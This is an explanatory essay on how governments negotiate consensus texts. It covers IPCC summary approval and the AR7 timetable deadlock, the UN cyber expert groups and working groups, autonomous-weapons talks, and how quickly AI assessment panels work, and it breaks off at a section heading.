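The volumes of an IPCC assessment run to thousands of pages, and few ministers read them. Ministers and their advisers read the summary for policymakers, which is usually about 30 pages long.

IPCC (2018) distinguishes three levels of endorsement. The summary, which scientists draft, needs "approval", so governments must agree on every line. The synthesis report, which draws the three volumes together, needs "adoption", which governments give section by section. The volumes need only "acceptance", which means governments agree that each is a comprehensive and balanced account of the research without debating its wording. Governments can therefore bargain over the summary but have much less influence on the chapters it summarizes.

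The IPCC involves governments this closely because they will use the report. Once officials have questioned the authors and agreed to the text, their governments should find the report harder to dismiss. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes this endorsement as a key part of the IPCC's perceived success.

### Who can change a sentence

In March 2023 governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of the sixth assessment's synthesis report. More than 650 people registered, from 135 of the IPCC's 195 member countries and from 121 observer organisations, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). The Bulletin's writers are the only reporters in these closed sessions. Observers, who included a Quaker group and the oil exporters' organisation OPEC, could speak but not block a sentence.

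Delegates can ask the authors to add, cut or reword something, but the authors decide whether the new wording is faithful to the underlying reports. In Interlaken, Iran wanted to mention natural causes of warming, and an author refused because those causes had made a minimal contribution. India asked for the lifetime of each greenhouse gas, and an author replied that scientists had no agreed figure for carbon dioxide. When Ecuador questioned a "high confidence" label, the chair ruled that such labels were up to the authors. No one could add new research either. Ukraine and the Quakers wanted a note on military emissions, but the underlying reports had not assessed them.

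The authors can keep false sentences out of the summary, but governments can still reject true ones, although preparation can improve the chances of approval. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage on the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. According to *Changing climate change*, the authors had heard rumours of the opposition and had taken care to support each sentence in their chapter. The passage was reportedly the last part of that summary to win approval.

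When delegates cannot agree on a sentence, the chair "parks" it and sends it to a smaller meeting, either a huddle or a contact group. A huddle is an informal conversation in a corner or side room. A contact group is larger and often has two chairs, one from a rich country and one from a developing country. Either group brings a proposal back to the full plenary, where any government can still object.

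### Three disputes in Interlaken

Paragraph B.6.1 of the 2023 draft gave the speed at which emissions would fall in computer models that keep warming to 1.5°C. Tanzania, backed by China, India and Saudi Arabia, thought the numbers did not belong in a summary and wanted to move them to a footnote. Luxembourg, Norway, the United States, Britain and others disagreed. Denmark proposed keeping the central estimates in the text and moving only the ranges, and Belgium suggested a table. The finding that emissions would have to peak before 2025 was in a footnote. Denmark and ten other countries wanted to move it to the main text, but Saudi Arabia opposed this.

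After a huddle on the paragraph, delegates argued at length over a footnote with projections for 2035. China wanted to delete it, while Norway, the United States, Britain and France wanted to keep it. After a second huddle, China proposed putting all the numbers in a table directly below the paragraph. The authors agreed, and the plenary approved the new version on Sunday morning.

The table shows emissions falling from 2019 levels by 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035. The 2035 figure had nearly been dropped, but the compromise made it easier to find than in the draft. That December, at the climate summit in Dubai, governments quoted both figures in their first global stocktake, the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement.

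France asked on the first day for the summary to include a figure from the longer report that traced the steps from emissions to warming. Fifteen other countries agreed, but Saudi Arabia, India and China did not. India suggested adding a second figure, on historical and regional emissions, to give a fuller picture. Delegates met in a huddle but could not agree on either figure, so both stayed in the longer report, where far fewer people will see them.

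Late on Saturday, Denmark, Norway and Germany asked for a sentence saying that solar and wind power were now cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions. Saudi Arabia strongly opposed it. The authors instead proposed saying that keeping high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than switching to cleaner ones. India and Brazil thought even this favoured rich countries, but the plenary approved it. The same paragraph still reports that the unit cost of solar energy fell by 85 per cent between 2010 and 2019.

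### How much the text changes

These are the disputes that reporters noticed. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) studied the changes more systematically in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. They compared drafts with approved texts, scored both for reading ease, and followed the summary of the 2014 volume on impacts through every round of revision.

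Every approved summary was longer than its draft, by between 17 and 53 per cent, according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. Passages on observed temperatures grew by 67 per cent, and text on the "hiatus", an apparent slowdown in surface warming after 1998, grew by 137 per cent. Governments seem to have wanted more explanation of the findings that sceptics were attacking. But the most politically sensitive passages sometimes shrank, according to Carnegie Science's account of the study.

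In the summary that Mach and colleagues followed throughout, most revisions came before the plenary, as the authors answered written comments from governments. Those changes mainly made the text clearer and more rigorous. In the plenary, delegates asked for more examples and greater relevance to policy. Only some summaries became easier to read.

Christopher Field, one of the researchers, had co-chaired the group that produced the 2014 summary, and others had worked on its staff. They knew the process well but had some interest in its reputation. A word count also doesn't capture the kind of change Saudi Arabia obtained in Interlaken, since "may be more expensive" is about as long as "is cheaper".

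### The missing figures of 2014

The best-known deletions came in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the summary of the volume on cutting emissions. Several figures in the draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed each group's emissions and how they had changed. Emissions had grown fastest in the upper-middle-income group, which included China and Brazil.

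This was awkward because the 1992 climate convention sorts countries differently. It has a fixed list of industrialised countries that were expected to cut emissions first. China, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia are not on that list, and they were among the countries that objected to the new grouping. In 2014 governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and a new grouping in an IPCC summary could have strengthened the case for asking more of emerging economies. Delegates could not agree on a grouping, so they removed the figures and the accompanying text. The material stayed in the chapters and in the technical summary, a longer digest that governments do not approve line by line.

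Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, had a similar experience with another part of the summary. In a contact group that lasted about two hours, governments cut nearly three-quarters of the text on that subject. They removed some examples because one or two countries disliked them. Stavins thought the document should be called a summary *by* policymakers, but he did not accuse the delegates of bad faith, since they were doing their job of defending their countries' interests. According to a follow-up post in Resources, the full volumes were still largely accurate and objective.

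Contributors to the same volume disagreed in *Science* that July. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi regretted the loss of the figures. They argued that policymakers need to know which kinds of country are emitting more, and that researchers should develop better ways to group them. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha answered that no grouping is politically neutral. Sorting countries by current income draws attention to recent growth in emerging economies, while sorting them by total emissions since the industrial revolution would draw attention to Europe and the United States. They thought the volume's authors should have anticipated the objection. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the volume, and Jan Minx defended the approval process as a joint effort, comparing scientists to mapmakers and governments to navigators.

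Dubash and colleagues were right about the figures, but their argument supports printing several groupings more than printing none. The next mitigation summary, in 2022, printed several. One of its figures, which governments approved, shows each region's yearly emissions, share of historical emissions and emissions per person side by side.

### Is approval worth the trouble?

Approval can improve a text, because officials who have to explain a summary to a minister are good judges of whether it makes sense. In Interlaken, a figure that showed positive and negative effects on "water scarcity" puzzled delegates, since more scarcity is presumably bad. The authors changed the label to "physical water availability".

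Approval also makes a report harder to dismiss. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate summit in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report, agreeing only to "note" it. But they were left disputing the wording. None of the four could plausibly say that the scientists had ignored its comments, and other governments could point out that all four had accepted every line of the summary.

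But approval also encourages governments to bargain over findings. In Interlaken, Germany and France wanted to describe the limits of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Saudi Arabia warned that it would then want matching language about the limits of solar power and other renewables. A summary produced this way may look balanced because each side has insisted on a caveat, whether or not the evidence calls for both.

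Line-by-line approval is also slow. In 1995 delegates spent two days debating whether to call human influence on the climate "appreciable" or "discernible", according to the climate scientist Michael Mann, cited in *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*. The 2023 session finished 49 hours late. By then all the African delegates had gone home, and the remaining governments had informally agreed to make only essential changes. When China asked why "countries" had become "regions" in one sentence, an author replied that the authors were too exhausted to remember.

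### A dispute about dates

Authors can refuse a change to a sentence, but governments alone decide when the IPCC will publish its reports. The current cycle, the seventh, began in July 2023, and governments have failed to agree on a timetable at six meetings in a row. In earlier cycles they took between seven months and almost two years to settle one, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff.

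The next global stocktake is due to finish at the COP33 climate summit in November 2028. The European Union, small island states, the least developed countries and many Latin American governments want all three volumes out before then. After the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa, Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* reported that Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus favoured 2029 for the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions. China and Kenya have also asked for more time.

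Delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed seven proposals to four (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

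The stocktake's technical phase, when experts go through the evidence, ends in June 2028. Under all four options, only the physical science volume would arrive in time for it. The faster options would still get the other two volumes to governments before the final political talks, though under option 4 the last volume would arrive only a month before them.

Countries that want a slower pace say that their scientists need longer to publish research and that their officials cannot review several long drafts at once. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, said that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive", according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a Reuters story. Supporters of 2028 reply that the schedule is not unusually tight. By Carbon Brief's dates, option 1 would take five years and two months from the start of the cycle to the last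 volume, compared with six years for the fifth assessment and five years and one month for the fourth. That is faster than the most recent cycles but not unprecedented, although authors now have far more research to read than in 2007.

Some of the countries that want a slower schedule are clearly obstructing, but others have legitimate concerns about inclusion, according to Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva and spoke to Carbon Brief. The least developed countries, which have the fewest scientists and officials to spare, want the reports in 2028, which weakens the argument that a fast schedule is unfair to poor countries. Zambia suggested meeting the 2028 deadline while avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support. Delegates also discussed, but did not adopt, a proposal to pay for two representatives from each developing country instead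 of one. This could have raised the cost of finishing the assessment by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock*. Money and better planning could probably resolve Kenya's complaint, but not Saudi Arabia's objection that the IPCC should not fit its work around the stocktake at all.

The IPCC's principles allow a vote on procedural questions if consensus fails. The timetable is arguably such a question, but governments have kept looking for consensus. A vote would probably produce an earlier date, since most countries want one, according to the climate scientist Bill Hare, quoted in Carbon Brief. But the losing side would still have to approve the summaries line by line, and could retaliate by obstructing that approval.

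The United States missed the February 2025 session in Hangzhou, the first US absence in the IPCC's history, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced US withdrawal from the panel. Reuters describes the country as the IPCC's biggest funder. American scientists still work on the reports as authors, but no US official will help to approve them. In Interlaken the US delegation often urged others to trust the authors' wording, so its absence may make the authors' job harder, though a hostile US delegation could have made it harder still.

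Governments also failed to agree on a budget in Addis Ababa, which left the IPCC with a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They resumed the talks online on 1 December. Early on 4 December they approved a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a session in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had said that publishing everything in 2028 would require a decision by the end of 2026, but he called the budget deal encouraging. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science volume, thought the IPCC's announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions. In Singapore, governments are also due to consider a special report on cities, the first major report of the cycle.

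## How government experts negotiate: cyber operations and autonomous weapons

The members of a Group of Governmental Experts write its report themselves, so unlike the IPCC, it has no separate authors who can refuse a change. The General Assembly has set up six of these groups on cyber operations, which include attacks by one state on another's computer systems. All six worked by consensus on much the same task, studying the threats and suggesting ways for states to cooperate against them. Andrey Krutskikh of Russia and Michele Markoff of the United States sat in the groups that finished in 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2017. The six groups are therefore close to a repeated experiment, although their size, their other members and relations between the great powers changed from one to the next.

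| Years | Members | Chair from | Main dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 15 | Russia | Not stated officially | No report |
| 2009–10 | 15 | Russia | Whether states needed new rules | Five recommendations |
| 2012–13 | 15 | Australia | Whether existing international law applied | Agreement that it did |
| 2014–15 | 20 | Brazil | Self-defence and the law of war | Eleven voluntary norms |
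| 2016–17 | 25 | Germany | Self-defence, countermeasures and the law of war | No report |
| 2019–21 | 25 | Brazil | How to mention the law of war | Guidance on the eleven norms |

### From no report to eleven norms

The first group met for a total of four weeks and produced nothing. The Secretary-General's account, *Group of Governmental Experts* (UN, 2005), gives the "complexity of the issues involved" as the only reason.

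The second group also had 15 members, 11 of them states that had belonged to the first, and Krutskikh was again the chairman. This time the members agreed on a three-page text. They recommended more talks on norms, confidence-building measures, information exchanges, help for poorer countries and work on common definitions. Russia wanted new international rules for cyberspace, while the United States preferred to rely on existing law. The UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2010) accommodated both positions, noting that existing agreements already contained relevant norms and that states could develop more over time.

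In 2013 the third group agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, "is applicable" to states' use of information technology. Until then a government could have argued that no law covered cyber operations. The UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013) also confirmed that states have sovereignty over the computer infrastructure on their territory, a point that matters greatly to Russia and China. Members left how the law applied for further study. They also "noted" a draft code of conduct from China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, without supporting or rejecting it.

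The fourth group, with 20 members, went furthest. The UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists eleven voluntary norms. Under three of them, states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public, attack another country's computer emergency teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for illegal cyber operations. The other eight cover what states should do, such as protect their own infrastructure, help a state under attack and report software flaws.

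The members made the norms acceptable by qualifying them. The norm on critical infrastructure covers only operations that are "contrary to" a state's obligations under international law. A military power could therefore accept it and still plan to disable an enemy's power station in wartime, if the laws of war allowed that. The report also protects states that expected accusations, by stating that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government and that accusations should be substantiated.

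Self-defence was harder to agree on. The United States wanted the report to cite Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack. Other states blocked any mention of the article or the words "self-defense", according to The Cipher Brief, a security news site. Members settled on "the inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law". Article 51 also contains the words "inherent right", so American lawyers could read the phrase as including self-defence, though lawyers elsewhere could disagree.

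They treated international humanitarian law, the rules that limit how armies fight, in the same way. The report lists its principles of "humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction", but doesn't name the law and adds the words "where applicable".

### The collapse of 2017

The next group had 25 members and tried to replace the hints with plain statements. According to *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, the negotiations failed over paragraph 34 of the draft, which dealt with three areas of law that govern different situations.

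Self-defence allows a state to use force after an armed attack. Countermeasures are for lesser wrongs and may not involve force. They are otherwise illegal acts, such as suspending a treaty obligation or perhaps disabling a foreign server, that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. Humanitarian law applies once an armed conflict has started, whoever started it, and forbids attacks on civilians.

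On the last day, 23 June, the Cuban and American experts both explained why there was no report. The Cuban expert, Miguel Rodríguez, rejected wording that would treat malicious cyber activity as equivalent to an armed attack (Rodríguez, 2017, *Declaration by Miguel Rodríguez, Representative of Cuba*). He argued that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war and let powerful states that merely claimed to be victims punish weaker ones with sanctions or even military action. Cuba also rejected the reference to humanitarian law, arguing that it would legitimise war in cyberspace.

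Markoff thought the same draft did too little. In her *Explanation of Position* (Markoff, 2017), she called for clear statements on all three areas and warned that a report without them would be a "potentially destabilizing signal". She argued that states would be less likely to overreact if they knew which responses were lawful, and that potential attackers would know their victims could respond. She concluded that those who refused to affirm the law believed they were free to act in cyberspace without limits.

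So the draft failed because of objections from more than one state. Cuba objected that it went too far, and the United States objected that it didn't go far enough, so any change that satisfied one would have made the other more opposed. Russia and China also reportedly rejected the text, according to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017).

The American side had the better legal argument. According to Just Security's analysis, no international lawyer could deny in 2017 that these rules applied to cyber operations. Rules that limit how armies fight don't permit them to start a war, just as rules on treating prisoners don't encourage anyone to take prisoners. The UN Charter, including Article 51, already bound all the members' governments, whether or not the group mentioned it.

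Cuba had a better point about power, since a right to respond is most useful to states with good intelligence agencies and strong cyber forces. The 2010 group, which had an American member, had agreed that victims often have to infer who attacked them from circumstantial evidence. Other countries may be unable to check whether a victim has identified the right culprit. A small state could reasonably worry about this without wanting to attack anyone. Markoff's explanation of the objectors' motives may fit some governments, but the Cuban statement doesn't prove it.

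Both sides could also accept failure, because the 2015 report remained available and each could keep interpreting its ambiguous phrases in its own way. Cuba had another reason to accept it. It wanted a treaty and a group open to every state, and the failure of a small group supported the argument for an open one. The chair, Karsten Geier of Germany, kept the talks open after the final session and circulated a revised text in July, according to a second article in The Cipher Brief, but could not get agreement.

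The group lost a lot by failing to agree, because its members had made progress on other issues. Markoff mentioned common understandings on how to carry out the voluntary norms and build confidence, and said that the work had been "in vain". The Secretary-General's account, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts* (2017), lists the subjects of the drafts and then records only that the group reached no consensus. A body that could publish minority views, or a list of options, might have been able to publish the chapters its members had agreed on.

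### Two rival groups

In 2017 governments agreed only on a one-sentence decision to keep the subject on the General Assembly's agenda, according to APC, a network of groups that campaign on internet rights. A year later Russia and the United States each put forward a resolution proposing its own group.

Russia wanted an Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), which it described as more democratic than the small expert groups, in which most countries had never had a seat. The United States wanted another Group of Governmental Experts and said its text followed earlier resolutions adopted by consensus. The UN's *First Committee Approves 27 Texts* records that the disarmament committee approved the Russian draft by 109 votes to 45 and the American one by 139 to 11. At least 55 states must have voted for both. Indonesia and Singapore did, and said the two groups could complement each other.

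The rivalry was also about the 2015 agreement. The Russian text, which became the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2018), "welcomes" 13 rules from the earlier reports. Several delegates complained that it distorted the originals by taking excerpts from them, and a comparison of the texts supports their complaint. The resolution includes the warning that accusations against states should be substantiated, but omits the indirect references to self-defence and the law of war. It also affirms a right and duty to combat "false or distorted news", which was not among the 2015 norms.

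In the full Assembly, 119 states voted for the Russian resolution, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA adopts Russian proposal on cybersecurity*. Cuba had asked for an open group on the day the 2017 talks collapsed, and it welcomed the group's creation in *73 UNGA* (2019), a statement to the group's first meeting.

### Two agreements in 2021

The OEWG had to reach consensus among all UN member states, and its mandate covered most of the questions on which 25 experts had failed to agree. It still adopted a report in March 2021.

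Its chair, the Swiss ambassador Jürg Lauber, made this possible by limiting the report to what every state could accept and putting the disputed arguments and proposals for new norms into a separate chair's summary, which states did not have to endorse. Most of what stayed in the report came from the 2013 and 2015 agreements. Governments could also publish their reservations, which the secretariat collected in the UN's *Compendium of statements in explanation of position on the final report* (2021). Delegations that lost an argument could therefore still have their views recorded in a UN document.

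The report reaffirmed that international law applied but did not mention humanitarian law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had tried to overcome Cuba's 2017 objection. In its statement to the group, the ICRC said that international humanitarian law "should not be construed, or interpreted, as legitimizing" the resort to conflict, and it proposed a new paragraph to make that point. The wording did not satisfy all the states in the open group.

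A similar idea worked in the smaller group, the sixth Group of Governmental Experts, which again had 25 members. On 28 May 2021 it agreed on the UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). The report names international humanitarian law, which the 2015 report did not, but adds three limits. The law applies only in armed conflict, states need to study how and when its principles apply to cyber operations, and, in an almost word-for-word answer to Cuba's objection, recalling those principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict".

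The members repeated the 2015 formula on self-defence and "noted again" the inherent right to take measures. They did not mention countermeasures in their section on international law. For states that wanted a treaty, they acknowledged that binding obligations might follow, "if appropriate". They settled one of the three disputes of 2017 and postponed the other two.

They could also record their disagreements separately, because the Assembly had asked for a compendium in which participating states could set out how they thought international law applied. The United States could explain its view of self-defence there without asking Russia to sign it. Readers of the consensus report have to consult the compendium to see how far apart the governments still are.

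Most of the new material was practical guidance on the eleven norms. For example, the experts advised a state that has been attacked to examine the attack's technical features, scale and wider context, and to consult the other state concerned, before deciding who was responsible. This is more useful to an official than a general instruction to consider "all relevant information".

### Who may attend the talks

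A second OEWG, which also worked by consensus, ran from 2021 to 2025. On 11 July 2025, in the fourth year of Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine, it adopted its *Final report of the open-ended working group*. States again recorded their differences, in the UN's *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025). But they agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent negotiating body, the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly set up at the end of 2025.

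The second OEWG had let any government veto the attendance of an outside organisation, and the Global Mechanism inherited a similar rule. One objection is enough to block an organisation. The objecting state does not have to give a reason, and the organisation cannot appeal, though the chair may spend up to three months trying to change the state's mind. According to *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026), states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied in 2026, and Russia alone objected to 43, including universities, think tanks and cybersecurity companies.

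Russia argues that participating organisations should be objective and impartial, and that some applicants had made politicised statements, according to Kommersant. European states rejected some Russian organisations. A rule against partisan groups might be defensible if it were applied to all groups alike. Under the present rule, each government can reject its own critics without evidence.

The exclusions also deprive the talks of knowledge. Hakmeh and Kaspar point out that many of these organisations run networks, respond to attacks or share information about threats, sometimes before governments know how serious an attack is. Outsiders could still take part in an online dialogue the chair held on 17 July, where APC (2026) made a statement, and in a discussion during the July session. But a security company that speaks at a separate dialogue cannot correct a delegate's technical mistake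 in the main debate.

The Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July, under Egriselda López of El Salvador. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of summaries from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists debates on threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with weaker defences. Delegates adopted the agenda without objection. In the debates, they repeated their disagreement of 2010, with Russia and others wanting binding rules and the United States and most Western states wanting the rules to stay voluntary.

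They also disagreed about the threat. The Russian delegate thought the greatest danger was the use of information technology to undermine a state's sovereignty or interfere in its affairs. Russia also wanted the Mechanism to discuss the "militarisation of the private sector", meaning the work that large technology companies do for their home countries' armed forces and intelligence services. Western governments, which rely on some of these companies to defend their networks, are unlikely to list them as threats.

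By October the dispute had moved to the General Assembly's First Committee, where Russia introduced a draft resolution favouring a binding treaty. France said that Russia's conduct contradicted the principles it advocated there. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control the Mechanism from outside because it could not control it from within. Russia said the accusations were baseless and its text was neutral. Because the Mechanism is permanent, states no longer have to negotiate a new mandate every few years, but they still use resolutions to reopen what it has agreed.

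### Autonomous weapons

Governments have taken a similar approach to weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. They negotiate by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers.

In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed 11 guiding principles. They affirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They also agreed that states should assess risks when they design and test such weapons, and should not describe machines as if they were human. The principles do not ban anything or define how much human control is enough.

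Russia, China and Cuba all accepted humanitarian law here, only two years after Cuba had rejected it in the cyber talks. The setting probably explains much of the difference. In 2017, Cuba objected to what a reference to humanitarian law might imply about cyberspace. The weapons convention is itself part of that law, so nobody could claim that mentioning the law there would militarize a peaceful field.

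Before the review conference in November 2026, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether they would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

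The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) cites diplomats as saying that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week. The Greek news site InfoCom reported that delegates spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words. Because of the procedural quarrel, they never reviewed how states were carrying out the existing treaty, which was one of the purposes of the conference.

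They gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Asking for a later recommendation is a familiar way to postpone a disagreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

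Both reactions are fair. After more than ten years of talks, the group has for the first time been told to produce an instrument and given a deadline, but the same three military powers can still block it in 2028. Some observers therefore suggest negotiating outside the convention. Governments banned landmines this way in the 1990s and cluster bombs in the 2000s, though the United States and Russia joined neither treaty. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stricter than anything the convention produces, but it might not bind the countries that make most of the weapons.

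### Rules without a risk assessment

The cyber groups agreed on rules of conduct and some points of law. They produced hardly any joint assessment of technical risk, although the General Assembly had asked them to study existing and potential threats.

The 2010, 2015 and 2021 reports each have a short section on threats, but none of these sections gives a figure for the number or cost of attacks, names a particular attack, or estimates the probability of a danger. The experts wrote in 2015 that the risk of harmful attacks on critical infrastructure was "both real and serious". A power company could not tell from this how likely an attack was, or which defence to buy first.

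The experts' wording on terrorism shows how the text developed. In 2010 they found few signs that terrorists had tried to disable computer systems, a factual claim that new evidence could overturn. In 2015 they called terrorist use of the technology, including for such attacks, "an increasing possibility". In 2021 they repeated this sentence almost unchanged. If the possibility had been increasing for six years, some evidence should have been available, but the 2021 report gives none. Members had evidently found it easier to reaffirm old wording than to agree on what had happened since.

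The reports had some value as descriptions. In 2021 the experts noted a "worrying increase" in covert information campaigns by states, and drew attention to threats to the health sector during the pandemic. Even this took some effort to agree on, because governments suspected one another of both. But the experts did not specify which campaigns they meant or how they measured the increase.

The choice of members was partly responsible. In 2010 they included officials from the British and French information security agencies, a director of India's computer emergency team and an associate professor from an Estonian IT college. In 2017, 18 of the 25 members were diplomats or foreign ministry officials. They were well suited to negotiating over international law but would have needed a lot of help to assess the vulnerability of a power grid.

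Better engineers would have solved only part of the problem, because much of the evidence on cyber attacks belongs to intelligence agencies and private companies. A government that shares its evidence may reveal how it watches its rivals. A detailed account of an attack also raises the question of who carried it out, and the suspected state may be a member of the group. Seismologists avoided a similar difficulty by practising on earthquakes, and cyber experts could perhaps begin with criminal attacks or accidental failures, where states have less to hide. The 2015 group suggested that the UN's disarmament research institute or outside think tanks could study some concepts, but it did not set up a joint technical study.

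States can sometimes agree on a rule without a shared estimate of risk. For example, they can agree not to attack computer emergency response teams even if they do not know how often such attacks happen. But they need a shared estimate to decide how much to spend, which threat to deal with first, or whether a new technology has changed the danger.

### Did more members make agreement harder?

In the cyber negotiations, small groups were not clearly more likely to agree than large ones. Two of the three groups of 15 reached agreement, as did the one group of 20 and one of the two groups of 25. Seventeen states belonged to both groups of 25. The two open-ended working groups, which were open to all 193 member states, both adopted final reports. That outcome would have been close to impossible if states decided independently, as the simple model of consensus assumes.

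Eight groups are too few to show that size has no effect. A group's size may also affect what its report contains more than whether the group agrees on one. The best comparison is between the two 2021 reports, which governments approved less than three months apart. Only the report by the 25 experts named humanitarian law, although both the expert group and the open group included the United States, Russia and China. Great-power rivalry therefore cannot explain the difference on its own.

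Which states took part probably mattered more than how many. Cuba had been in the group that failed in 2017 but not in the one that succeeded in 2021, and it could take part in the OEWG. Unlike an open group, a small group may leave out the state most likely to object to a sentence. That helps the small group write a stronger text, but it also gives the absent state a good reason to disregard the result. Russia won support for the OEWG in 2018 partly by appealing to countries that had been left out.

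Political relations alone do not explain the record either. The earlier groups worked in a better international climate, as The Cipher Brief noted of those before 2017, but governments also reached agreement in 2025, during a major war in Europe. By then they had several agreed texts to copy from, and chairs had learned to put disputed views in a separate document. Reusing old wording made it much easier for 193 states to agree, but it also meant they agreed on less that was new.

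## Speed against inclusiveness

In 2021, cyber negotiators could reuse wording from 2015 because most of it dealt with law and conduct, which change slowly. Scientists who assess AI cannot rely on old text for long, since a sentence about what AI systems can do may be wrong within a year. Each extra round of comments makes their report less current. But a panel that skips those rounds may miss corrections, and governments can more easily ignore a report they had no part in.

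### How long each body took

The bodies below did different jobs, so the times they took are only roughly comparable. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities, come from outside the UN.

| Body | Time taken | Who wrote the text | Who reviewed or approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts on nuclear tests, 1958 | Seven weeks | Delegations from two blocs | The delegations themselves |
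| Working Group on Internet Governance, 2004–05 | Seven months | 40 members | The members, after open consultations |
| Sixth Group of Governmental Experts on cyber operations, 2019–21 | About 18 months from its first meeting | 25 government experts | The experts themselves |
| IPCC | Six to seven years for a full cycle | 234 authors and review editors for the 2021 volume alone | Experts and governments in two rounds, then governments again for the summary |
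| International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | About a year from the start of planning | Over 30 writers | Specialists first, then government nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 edition | Two months from meeting to report | A small writing team | Over 100 participants, in several rounds |
| UN AI panel, preliminary report | Under four months from its first meeting | 40 experts | The experts themselves |

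Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that biodiversity assessments take about three years. Oweke calls these long cycles infamous but says they give reviewers time to test the drafts.

The time a panel takes depends more on the successive stages of its work than on the number of people involved. More people contributed to the International AI Safety Report than to the UN AI panel's report, and the 25 cyber experts took longer than either. A thousand reviewers can read a draft in the same month, but the authors cannot respond until the comments arrive, and governments cannot approve a summary until the authors have finished it. A panel can therefore consult many people fairly quickly if it does not need their consent.

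The UN AI panel looks slower when measured from its mandate. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and its members first met in March 2026. Governments and officials took more than half of the time between the mandate and the July report to choose the members. They will not have to do this every year, because members serve for three years.

Once the experts met, they saved time by attempting less. Bengio told the Assembly in June that a comprehensive report had never been possible by July, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members split into seven working groups, and everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. After meeting in Madrid for three days in April, they added a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions. Most members had two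 or three meetings a week.

Ressa told the same meeting that national differences had not been the hardest part, and that members from different countries had agreed surprisingly easily on most issues. She was speaking to the governments that had appointed the panel, so she had reason to be positive. But her account fits the timetable. The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries and still finished on time, and none of them had to wait for instructions from a government.

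### How fast the subject moves

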